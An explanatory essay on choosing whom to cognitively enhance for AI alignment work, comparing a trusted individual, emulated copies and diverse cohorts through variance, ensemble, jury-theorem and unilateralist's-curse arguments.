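# Diverse cohorts or copies of one person: whom to select for cognitive enhancement

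## The choice of whom to enhance

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that makes a person much better at solving problems by thinking. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence propose it because researchers considerably more capable than any living scientist might work out how to design powerful AI safely. But an intervention strong enough to change how well people think may also change what they want, and a very capable person with bad aims is hard to stop. It therefore matters whom the organisers of such a programme choose. They could enhance one person they trust, many copies of that person, a small team, a larger group with different values and backgrounds, or anybody who wants it.

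### The routes and where they stand in 2026

Drugs act on attention, memory or wakefulness for as long as a person takes them. Implants would link the brain to a computer. Genetic methods select or change the DNA that shapes the brain, in embryos or, more speculatively, in adults. Emulation would run a model of a particular person's brain on a computer. None of these methods has yet produced a large gain in general problem-solving. Genetic methods used on embryos can only enhance people who do not exist yet, and emulation would allow copies of one person, so these two methods affect the choice of whom to enhance the most.

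Parents can already buy embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's genome and adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the parents decide which embryo to implant. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. ASRM (2025), the American professional society for reproductive medicine, concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use even against diseases such as diabetes, because the scores account for only a small percentage of the variation between patients. Scientists disagree about the companies' promise of smarter children, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026).

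Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle go further than choosing among a couple's existing embryos. The usual tool, CRISPR, finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts or rewrites it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check, so a clean test may miss bad edits elsewhere. Experts also doubt that editing would work for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes and on upbringing. In the United States, a rider on the annual spending bills keeps the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Companies are still working on the technology. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported on Origin Genomics, a New York firm that is testing repairs to disease-causing genes.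 Even if a clinic implanted an embryo edited for intelligence today, the resulting person would probably not start serious research before the late 2040s.

An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing their internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. This difference matters a lot for trust, because a model that imitates a careful researcher's reports may not share the researcher's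 reasons for being careful.

No one is close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece of human brain in which scientists have imaged individual connections measures about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons in it. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. Work on fruit flies is much further along, but even there the claims go beyond the results. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced for the company Eon Systems that a model built from a fly's wiring diagram was driving a simulated body with 91% behavioural accuracy. A rebuttal, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, pointed out that the brain model only chose among commands such as walking or grooming, and that ready-made software in the simulated body carried them out. Replacing the brain model with a few simple rules would have produced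 much the same video.

In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, cautioned that such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. A Stanford initiative now aims to build a digital twin of the human brain, a model to be trained on five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its feasibility. By the definitions above, a model trained on recordings would count as an emulation only if it also reproduced the causes of what was recorded.

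### Why enhanced people might solve alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their makers intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everybody. They argue for enhancement in an online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They do not consider the problem unsolvable, but they think humans lack the ability to tell a real solution from an apparent one. Alchemists believed they were learning to turn lead into gold, and nothing in their own thinking alerted them to their mistake. In most fields people can survive such errors and correct them, but the first serious error with a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John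 von Neumann, who would notice their own rationalising and would expect a design to work only when it does.

They reject handing the problem to AI, because an AI able to solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous and people would have no way of checking its answer. They call humans "pre-aligned", meaning that even the smartest people share the basic prosocial motives of everyone else. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page for biotechnology researchers, adds that smarter people would also be better at designing treaties and institutions, and that faster progress in medicine and science would weaken the case for rushing to superhuman AI.

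Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancement alongside a halt to AI development, not as a way to win a race. They think a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades, and they say the plan cannot work while AI development continues. The halt makes the choice of whom to enhance more important, because a few enhanced researchers could have the decisive say over whether and how AI development resumes.

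### Value divergence and honest error

Suppose such a halt is in force, and the authority in charge asks twenty enhanced researchers whether a powerful AI design is safe to build. They wrongly answer that it is.

The enhanced people may have made a factual mistake. For example, the design might pass every test they ran but fail at a larger scale. In that case, they wanted what the authority wanted but misjudged how to get it. Alternatively, some of them may no longer want what the authority wants. One might have come to regard the survival of ordinary humans as unimportant, and another might expect to control the system once it runs. Value divergence is this kind of change, which leaves an enhanced person with aims the selectors would not have trusted.

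If researchers make an honest mistake, anyone who can point out the flaw can correct it, and they will be grateful. A researcher whose aims have diverged may already know about the flaw and can use the added intelligence to hide it. Greater intelligence should make honest mistakes rarer, but it doesn't make divergence less likely, and it makes someone whose aims have diverged more dangerous.

In practice the two overlap, as when a scientist attached to a theory stops looking for evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to catch themselves doing this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering, is a little more guarded. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he grants that even very smart people can bias their own thinking towards false beliefs, but expects this to be harder for people who understand a danger concretely.

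Emulation adds another way for values to change, since the copy can be slightly wrong. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether an imperfect human emulation would lose its values or its abilities first. If it lost its values first, it could still pass every test of competence.

The definition also leaves a hard case, in which a researcher who thinks longer and more clearly reaches moral conclusions that the selectors would accept if they could follow the argument. To selectors who can't follow it, this can look exactly like corruption. Under the definition, the selectors' judgment prevails, because they must decide whom to trust before they can follow the argument.

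### The options

The authority in the example could fill the twenty places in several ways, and it need not fill them all.

- It could enhance one researcher whom it trusts and rely on that single judgment.
- It could emulate the trusted researcher and run twenty copies of the model, which would begin as the same person and share out the work.
- It could enhance a small screened team, perhaps five people of proven good character who have passed the same tests.
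- It could assemble a deliberately varied cohort. A cohort is a group of different people whom the selectors enhance, and here they would look for twenty people from different countries, disciplines and moral traditions.
- It could open enhancement to everyone and draw its twenty judges from a large enhanced population, in which, as Benson-Tilsen argues, a moral majority could restrain the few who go wrong.

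The state of the technology limits these options. Reproductive genetics cannot enhance an adult whose character the authority already knows. The authority would have to choose parents or genomes, then wait about twenty years to see what kind of people the children became. Enhancing one trusted person or a screened team therefore requires a drug, an implant, gene editing in adults or an emulation, and none of these can yet provide the enhancement.

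A person's character before the procedure may also be a poor guide to whether they can be trusted afterward. A commenter quoted in *Biological superintelligence* finds it reasonable to upgrade only particularly moral people, but warns that the upgrade could affect the mind more strongly than any psychoactive drug.

### How serious is the problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that modestly enhanced people pose no major alignment problem. Such people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They would not have to keep their integrity while growing into minds millions of times larger, because they would only need to become smart enough to solve the problem they were enhanced to work on. The remaining difficulty is the familiar one of getting people with different interests and incentives to serve a common purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be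 tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

The word "modestly" matters because shared brain architecture is a strong reason for confidence about somebody slightly more capable than the best living mathematicians, but a weaker one the further enhancement goes. Visible altruism is evidence about the person before enhancement, so slow enhancement and a good institution are needed to give colleagues time to notice any later change and the power to respond.

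Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in a November 2025 essay. He was writing about using genetic methods to produce millions of enhanced people, but most of his argument also applies to a group of twenty. He does not find ordinary humans a reassuring starting point, because they want power and status, clever sociopaths already scheme successfully, and power tends to corrupt people who began well. People also vary, so each enhanced person may go wrong separately, whereas developers who align one AI model have aligned every copy of it. Cloning and a uniform upbringing would reduce this variation but not eliminate it, because chance affects how a brain develops.

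Millidge's other main argument is that AI systems are easier to understand and control than enhanced people. Developers know how an AI system learns and what data shaped it. They can read the reasoning that current systems write out, and they can pause a system, restore an earlier version or rerun it under other conditions. The authority in the example can do none of this with a researcher who votes yes. It also cannot easily learn in advance which genes produce trustworthy people at extreme levels of ability, because hardly any such people exist to study and every experiment takes a generation. Millidge concludes, in a passage that *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes, that enhancement "has a deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment".

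This objection is strongest against the varied cohort, where the selectors must get twenty separate cases right, and weakest against copies of one emulation, which an operator could pause and restore much like an AI system. Anyone persuaded by Millidge's argument about variance and control has a reason to prefer copies, if emulation ever works.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a LessWrong post, replies directly to Millidge. It first argues that if a being's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built, and people raised in present societies have fairly good values, then somewhat modified people in somewhat modified societies will have fairly good values too. It adds that biological enhancement is slow, which leaves time to think about each step, and that power would stay dispersed because enhanced people would grow up in many families, schools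 and nations.

The smoothness is an assumption, and it has counterexamples. A commenter under the fly rebuttal estimated that about a microgram of LSD reaching the brain is enough to drastically change how it works. The points about slowness and dispersal fit a society in which enhancement spreads through families. They fit much less well when one authority selects and employs twenty researchers, and they fail for emulations, which could be easy to copy and quick to alter.

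There is little evidence either way on whether intelligence itself changes values. In the discussion under the same reply, one participant suspected that more intelligence brings more power seeking, and another said they had never seen a scientific or statistical argument for it. The first participant recalled a paper linking high IQ to motivated reasoning, then withdrew the point because the finding had not replicated.

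Another commenter there accepts that some enhanced people will turn out badly but doesn't consider this decisive. The commenter would tolerate one psychopath in a hundred, because the other enhanced people can deal with them and even a psychopath would like to see alignment solved, but considers one in ten rather many. If each person's outcome is independent, a rate of one in a hundred leaves about four in five cohorts of twenty with no psychopaths, while one in ten means an average of two per cohort. The same commenter would feel fine handing the future to about ten enhanced clones of themselves, and suggests making different genetic edits in each so that they don't all share the same misalignment. Varying the edits matters because eighteen sound researchers can restrain two bad ones, but if the enhancement method itself caused the change, it may have affected all twenty.

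## How spreading influence over many people reduces risk

An authority with twenty places to fill does not know in advance whose values the enhancement will change, so it can give each person a small part of the influence and expect most of them to keep sound values. An investor who cannot tell which company will fail spreads money across many for the same reason. How much this helps depends less on the number of people than on whether their values tend to change together.

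### The variance of an average

Suppose the authority could score how far each person's values have diverged from the aims the selectors trusted, with zero meaning no divergence. A positive score means the person has become too willing to gamble with other people's lives, and a negative score means they have become so unwilling that they would block even a safe design. Real values differ in many more ways, but the calculation is the same for each.

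Nobody knows the scores before the enhancement. The variance s² measures this uncertainty for one person. It is the expected squared distance between the score and its mean, and its square root, s, is roughly the size of a typical divergence. The correlation r is 0 if knowing one person's score doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all the scores move together.

Now suppose the n members compromise with equal weight, so that the group acts on the average of their scores. To find the variance of that average, start with the sum of the scores. The variance of a sum contains each member's own variance, which gives n terms of s². It also contains a term for every ordered pair of different members. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and each adds rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

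variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the (1 − r)/n term shrinks as the group grows, so the variance never falls below rs². The average of twenty people with independent scores has a typical divergence of about 0.22s. This rises to 0.58s if r is 0.3, and to s if r is 1, the same as for one person.

It is often easier to think in terms of an effective number, which is the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance. The average of m independent people has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

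| Correlation r | 5 people count as | 20 people count as | 1,000 people count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the authority gains almost nothing by enhancing a thousand people instead of twenty. It would gain much more by keeping the twenty and lowering the correlation to 0.1, for example by using several enhancement methods if sharing a single method makes people change together. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, because there are no enhanced people yet in whom to measure the correlation.

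So far the scores have scattered around zero. But the enhancement might push everyone in the same direction, say by making all twenty researchers more reckless. Call this shared shift b. Each person's score is then b plus an individual departure, and the expected squared distance of the group's average from the trusted aims becomes:

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

b² does not depend on the number of people, so adding people cannot reduce it. With b and s both equal to 1 and r equal to 0.3, this distance is 2 for one person, about 1.34 for twenty and 1.3 for a million. Even if the million people were independent, the distance would still be 1.

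A positive correlation is also a shared shift, but nobody can predict its direction. The selectors may be able to compensate for a shift they expect. If they knew that a drug made people somewhat reckless, they could start with unusually cautious people.

### When a narrower range is worth having

A group that departs less from its expected position is more predictable, but not necessarily better. To see when spreading influence does more good on average, let x be the share of influence that people with sound values hold after the enhancement, and suppose that each person has an 80% chance of staying sound. The number of people and the correlation between their outcomes then affect the spread of x but not its expected value, which is always 80%.

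If the good achieved is proportional to x, spreading influence does not change the expected good. Relying on one person gives an 80% chance of achieving all the good and a 20% chance of achieving none. With twenty independent people, there is about a five-in-six chance that between fourteen and eighteen stay sound, so the result is usually close to 80% of the good. An authority that cares only about the expected good should be indifferent between the two.

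The expected good changes if the relation between influence and good is curved. For example, if x is the share of influence, half of the influence secures 75% of the good on the concave curve 2x − x², but only 25% on the convex curve x². The table gives the expected good as a percentage of the maximum.

| Who holds the influence | Proportional: x | Concave: 2x − x² | Convex: x² |
|---|---|---|---|
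| One person | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Twenty people, r = 0 | 80 | 95 | 65 |
| Twenty people, r = 0.3 | 80 | 91 | 69 |
| Twenty people, r = 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Spreading influence reduces risk in the concave case because the first sound people contribute the most, and an authority should then prefer people who change independently. In the convex case, spreading influence increases risk, because a cohort of twenty will usually contain a few unsound people and even a few do serious harm. The authority should then prefer twenty people who all stay sound or all go wrong together.

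Sharper curves give more extreme results. If two sound people out of twenty were enough to secure all the good, an independent cohort would be almost certain to succeed. If the task needed nineteen sound people, the cohort would succeed only about 7% of the time, compared with 80% for the single person.

Which curve is realistic depends partly on what people want. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a small group are total utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the society it wants and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each group would get nearly everything it cares about, although the majority would control only a tiny fraction of the resources. The majority's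 curve is steeply concave because one galaxy is enough for it, while the minority's is close to a straight line because twice as many galaxies allow twice as much wellbeing.

Growth in total resources can have a similar effect. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* considers people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their resources and who expect total resources to grow a thousandfold. Half of the new total is 500 times the original total, and 90% is 900 times. The natural logarithms of these multiples are 6.2 and 6.8. Suppose someone is sure of getting half but could gamble for 90%, and would be left with the equivalent of the original total, whose logarithm is zero, if they lost. They should gamble only if their chance of winning is above 91%. The argument depends on comparing both shares with the original total, because the gap between their logarithms is about 0.6 whether or not resources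 grow.

Putting more people in power also makes it more likely that at least one of them has the right values. If one person in ten would end up with such values, a single ruler has a 10% chance of having them, while a group of twenty independent people has an 88% chance of including at least one person who does. Forethought argues that such a minority could still secure much of what matters by trading with the others. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* also recommends distributing power widely, because gains from trade grow with the number of people who share power. But it warns against very fragmented government, because people must be able to coordinate to make these trades.

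Threats, however, can allow a few unsound members to do disproportionate harm. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them to extract concessions from someone who does. Forethought points out that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, people who carry out such threats with even a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the value of the future. In that case, a cohort that is 95% sound may do far less than 95% of the possible good. The same is true if one member can take a catastrophic step alone.

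### Groups that average their estimates

The authority also needs protection against honest error, and the mathematics there is better developed. Machine-learning researchers often combine the outputs of several neural networks, and they have worked out why this helps. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation for a group that averages numerical estimates:

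squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the group's average

The last term measures disagreement. Suppose the true answer is 10 and three researchers estimate 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The group's estimate is 11, and the members' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. Subtracting 6 from 7 leaves 1, the group's squared error. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a million identical networks provide no more information than one. Likewise, if all three researchers had estimated 14, they would not have disagreed and the group's squared error would have been 16.

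Disagreement can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. The group may still do worse than its best member, but the authority will rarely know in advance who that is. Some members can also add nothing to the group. Krogh and Vedelsby show that the best weight for a network is sometimes zero, because the network performs badly or duplicates the others.

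The authority can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer. Since the group's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their disagreement. If members disagree widely, some of them must be substantially wrong, but if they agree, they may be right or may share a mistake. Krogh and Vedelsby used this when training five networks to reproduce a simple curve. They repeatedly chose, from 800 random candidates, the example on which the networks disagreed most, and the networks learned significantly better than with random examples. An enhanced team could likewise choose to study next the questions on which its members disagree most.

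In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out that people often cite this relation to explain why all groups of models work, although it holds only for squared errors and plain averages. They proved that, for a wider range of error measures, the expected error equals the average bias plus the average variance minus the diversity. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over every way the training might have gone, so b² is its equivalent for a shift that everybody shares. They advise against simply maximising diversity, because making the members more different can also make each of them less accurate.

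This kind of subtraction doesn't work for yes-or-no answers that are either right or wrong, and disagreement can make a group less accurate on them. Suppose three people each have a 40% chance of getting a hard question right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% if the three always agreed.

### Majorities and correlated votes

Whether a design is safe to build is a yes-or-no question, so the best-known result that applies is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The modern version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of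 voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters, 83% with 21 and 98% with 101.

Secret voting does not make votes independent in this sense. Voters who never speak to one another may still have read the same misleading evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Learning that one of them was wrong makes it more likely that something misled them all. Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, extended the theorem to such voters and showed that its optimistic conclusion still holds as long as the average correlation between their votes is low enough.

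Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, explain why a very large group can still be wrong. For a given case, with the shared evidence held fixed, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But in some cases the shared evidence is misleading. Each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Suppose, for example, that the evidence is good in 80% of cases, where each researcher has a 70% chance of being right, and misleading in the other 20%, where each has a 30% chance. One researcher is then right 62% of the time and a majority of 21 is right 78% of the time, but no majority, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time. The 20% of cases with misleading evidence play the same role as the shared shift, and only better evidence or a new way of looking at the problem can reduce them. Dietrich and Spiekermann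 therefore defend the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable and reject the claim that huge groups are infallible.

Even without misleading evidence, a larger group can be less reliable than a smaller one. If each new voter is less likely to be right than the last, and that probability falls quickly enough towards one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows and ends up no better than a coin toss. An authority runs this risk if it fills its last places for the sake of variety alone.

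The other problem is that voters may copy an opinion leader. Suppose each voter would be right with probability p when judging alone, but has some chance of copying the leader instead. As the group grows, its majority vote approaches certainty of being right only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). For people who are right 60% of the time, this limit is about 17%, so the guarantee fails if a fifth of them copy one admired colleague.

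### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Engineers once hoped that keeping people apart would be enough to make their errors independent. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and adopts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will hardly ever fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

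Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

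Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in slightly under 1% of cases. However, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. The excess was 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain.

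Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both universities, which suggests that the faults did not come from habits students picked up at one university. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The student with the most professional experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as other students.

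Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second explanation should concern selectors who screen their researchers, because screening could catch individual peculiarities but miss the faults that the whole group shares with its examiners.

The failure counts also show that the effective number can make rare disasters seem less likely than they are. Joint failures were ten times as common as independence would predict, even though the counts imply an average correlation between programs of only about 0.02 (the average covariance divided by the average variance). At that correlation, the 27 programs count as about 18 independent ones. When each person is very unlikely to fail, even a weak common cause can account for most of the occasions on which several fail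 together.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked professionally for less than a year. Proponents of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the experiment. The original paper concludes only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

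In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification and again a million test cases. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. These failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' agents.

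Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which had failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The worst group of three failed 419 times. At the 95th percentile, voting barely reduced failures, from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three, because two programs that share a fault outvote the third. As the variance formula predicts, averaging removed most of the individual departures and left the shared one.

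Both experiments also show that people or programs can look different and still fail alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore measures differences in how programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs. In a cohort, differences in nationality or discipline correspond to the first measure, but the authority's protection comes from members not making the same mistakes.

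### Whether values have a right answer

The problems facing networks, juries and missile programs all have a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. The question of whether a design will stay under human control also has a correct answer, but the question of what the AI should be used for may not. Some critics of jury theorems say the same about political choices in general.

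Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that much depends on how the question is worded. Asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union invites a preference, whereas asking whether membership is better for the country appears to ask about a fact. McMurray, an economist at Brigham Young University, similarly distinguishes two functions of voting. A vote can pool information among people with common interests, or favour the larger group when interests conflict. If the twenty researchers still share the authority's aims, a vote of fifteen to five is good evidence that the design is safe. If their aims have diverged, it may only show which side has more members.

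The variance formula measures departures from whatever the selectors trusted, so it does not require moral truth. But averaging brings the group back towards that point only if the members' departures scatter around it, and Forethought gives reasons to doubt that they will. It compares moral reflection to a partly random walk, in which people who start together are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

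In a pure random walk, the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If twenty independent walkers each take twenty times as many steps as a single walker, their average position has the same variance as the single walker's position. If stronger enhancement lets people reflect for longer, it could cancel all the reduction in risk from choosing twenty people instead of one.

If there is a moral truth, enhanced people might instead move towards it together. Forethought thinks the correct view would probably seem very strange to most people today. The selectors would then mistake a large shared shift for corruption, as in the hard case of a researcher whose arguments they cannot follow. Forethought also doubts that people would act on such a view even if they came to believe it, so agreement about morality would not guarantee good behaviour.

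Values also can't always be averaged the way numerical estimates can. Estimates of 8 and 14 average to 11, but two people who each want everyone to worship their own god have no midpoint to settle on. In other cases, a compromise serves both sides well. Someone who values only happiness and someone who values mainly wisdom could agree on a society of people who are both happy and wise. When no such compromise exists, cohort members can only divide the influence between them, and the result depends on how much good each can do with a share.

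More similar people don't always find it easier to compromise. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god deserves it, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Either of them can probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with the other, even though Annie and Bob seem to have more in common.

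## When one person can act alone, and when a majority must agree

Averaging protects the authority when every member's influence feeds into one shared result. It gives no protection if one researcher can switch on a dangerous AI system alone, because the other nineteen cannot influence the outcome. Whether a bigger group is safer than a smaller one therefore depends largely on the decision rule, which sets how many members must agree before the group, or anyone in it, can take a consequential step.

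### Twenty people under two rules

Let p be the chance that a given person's values diverge, and suppose first that people diverge independently. Each person stays sound with probability 1 − p, so all n people stay sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them diverges is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a step needs k votes and every sound member votes against it, it goes ahead only when at least k members have diverged. The chance that exactly j people diverge is C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Adding up these chances gives:

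P(k or more diverge) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

If each of twenty people independently has a 5% chance (p) of diverging, the chance that at least one diverges is about 64%, and the chance that a majority of eleven or more diverge is about 5 in 10 billion. If their divergence were perfectly correlated, both chances would be 5%, the same as for one person.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a common cause, such as a flaw in the enhancement method, shifts everyone's values at once. Otherwise, each person has an independent 3% chance of diverging. Each person's total risk is still almost 5%. The chance of at least one divergent member is 0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − 0.97^20), or about 47%. The chance of a divergent majority is about 2%, nearly all of it from the common cause. Compared with the fully independent case, unilateral action is somewhat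 less likely, because the divergences bunch together, but a divergent majority is about 37 million times more likely.

The authority could instead rely on one exceptionally trusted person, whose chance of diverging is only 1%.

| Who is enhanced | Harm if one member can act alone | Harm if eleven must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty people, independent | 64% | 5 in 10 billion |
| Twenty people with a common cause | 47% | 2% |
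| Twenty people, perfectly correlated | 5% | 5% |
| One exceptionally trusted person | 1% | 1% (no vote needed) |

When anyone can act alone, the trusted person is by far the safest choice. Twenty independent people would match the trusted person's 1% risk only if each had a risk of about 1 in 2,000. Under majority rule, the twenty are far safer if they diverge independently, but the trusted person seems safer if their divergence has a common cause.

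That last comparison is misleading if the common cause is the enhancement method, because the trusted person has to undergo it too. Adding the 2% shared risk to their own 1% gives about 3%, which is worse than the majority's 2%. The 1% figure holds only if the trusted person can use a safer method, or if the common cause is something that affects groups, such as a persuasive ideology spreading among colleagues.

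The calculation for majorities is also optimistic because it assumes that sound members always vote against a harmful step. A very capable divergent member might persuade some of them to support it. Requiring eleven votes also achieves little if each researcher has the password and can act alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who all want the same good outcome can have a similar problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country decides for all of them.

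In their model, each person wants to act only if the action's true value is positive, but estimates that value with a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. A majority of the twenty would make it only about once in 15,000 cases.

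The highest estimate, rather than the average, determines whether anyone acts, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.2 above the truth and the highest of twenty is 1.9 above it. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Another of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how it worked until the late 1970s, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early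 to judge the decision to publish.

They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer has a bias towards action. They describe three ways of doing this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and people can still disagree after a full discussion. It also doesn't help when the dangerous step is releasing information.

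People can also correct their own estimates by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, since only then does their own decision matter. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where true values are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four, and extending the calculation to twenty gives about 1.8. Real people rarely know these distributions, or even how many others could act.

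The third way is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group when acting. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, but everyone would then depend on that person's judgment. A majority vote protects better against one person's error, and in the paper's five-person simulation it came close to the result that perfect knowledge would give. People who cannot hold a vote can try to predict its result. American microbiologists deferred in another way in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following year.

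Twenty researchers who work for one authority can easily talk and vote, so these remedies suit them. But the principle of conformity is meant for people acting for the common good, and a member whose values have diverged has no reason to follow it. That principle can control honest error, but guarding against diverged values requires a physical barrier, such as a system that starts only when eleven people enter their keys.

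### Does history favour people who act alone?

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote would have kept them secret.

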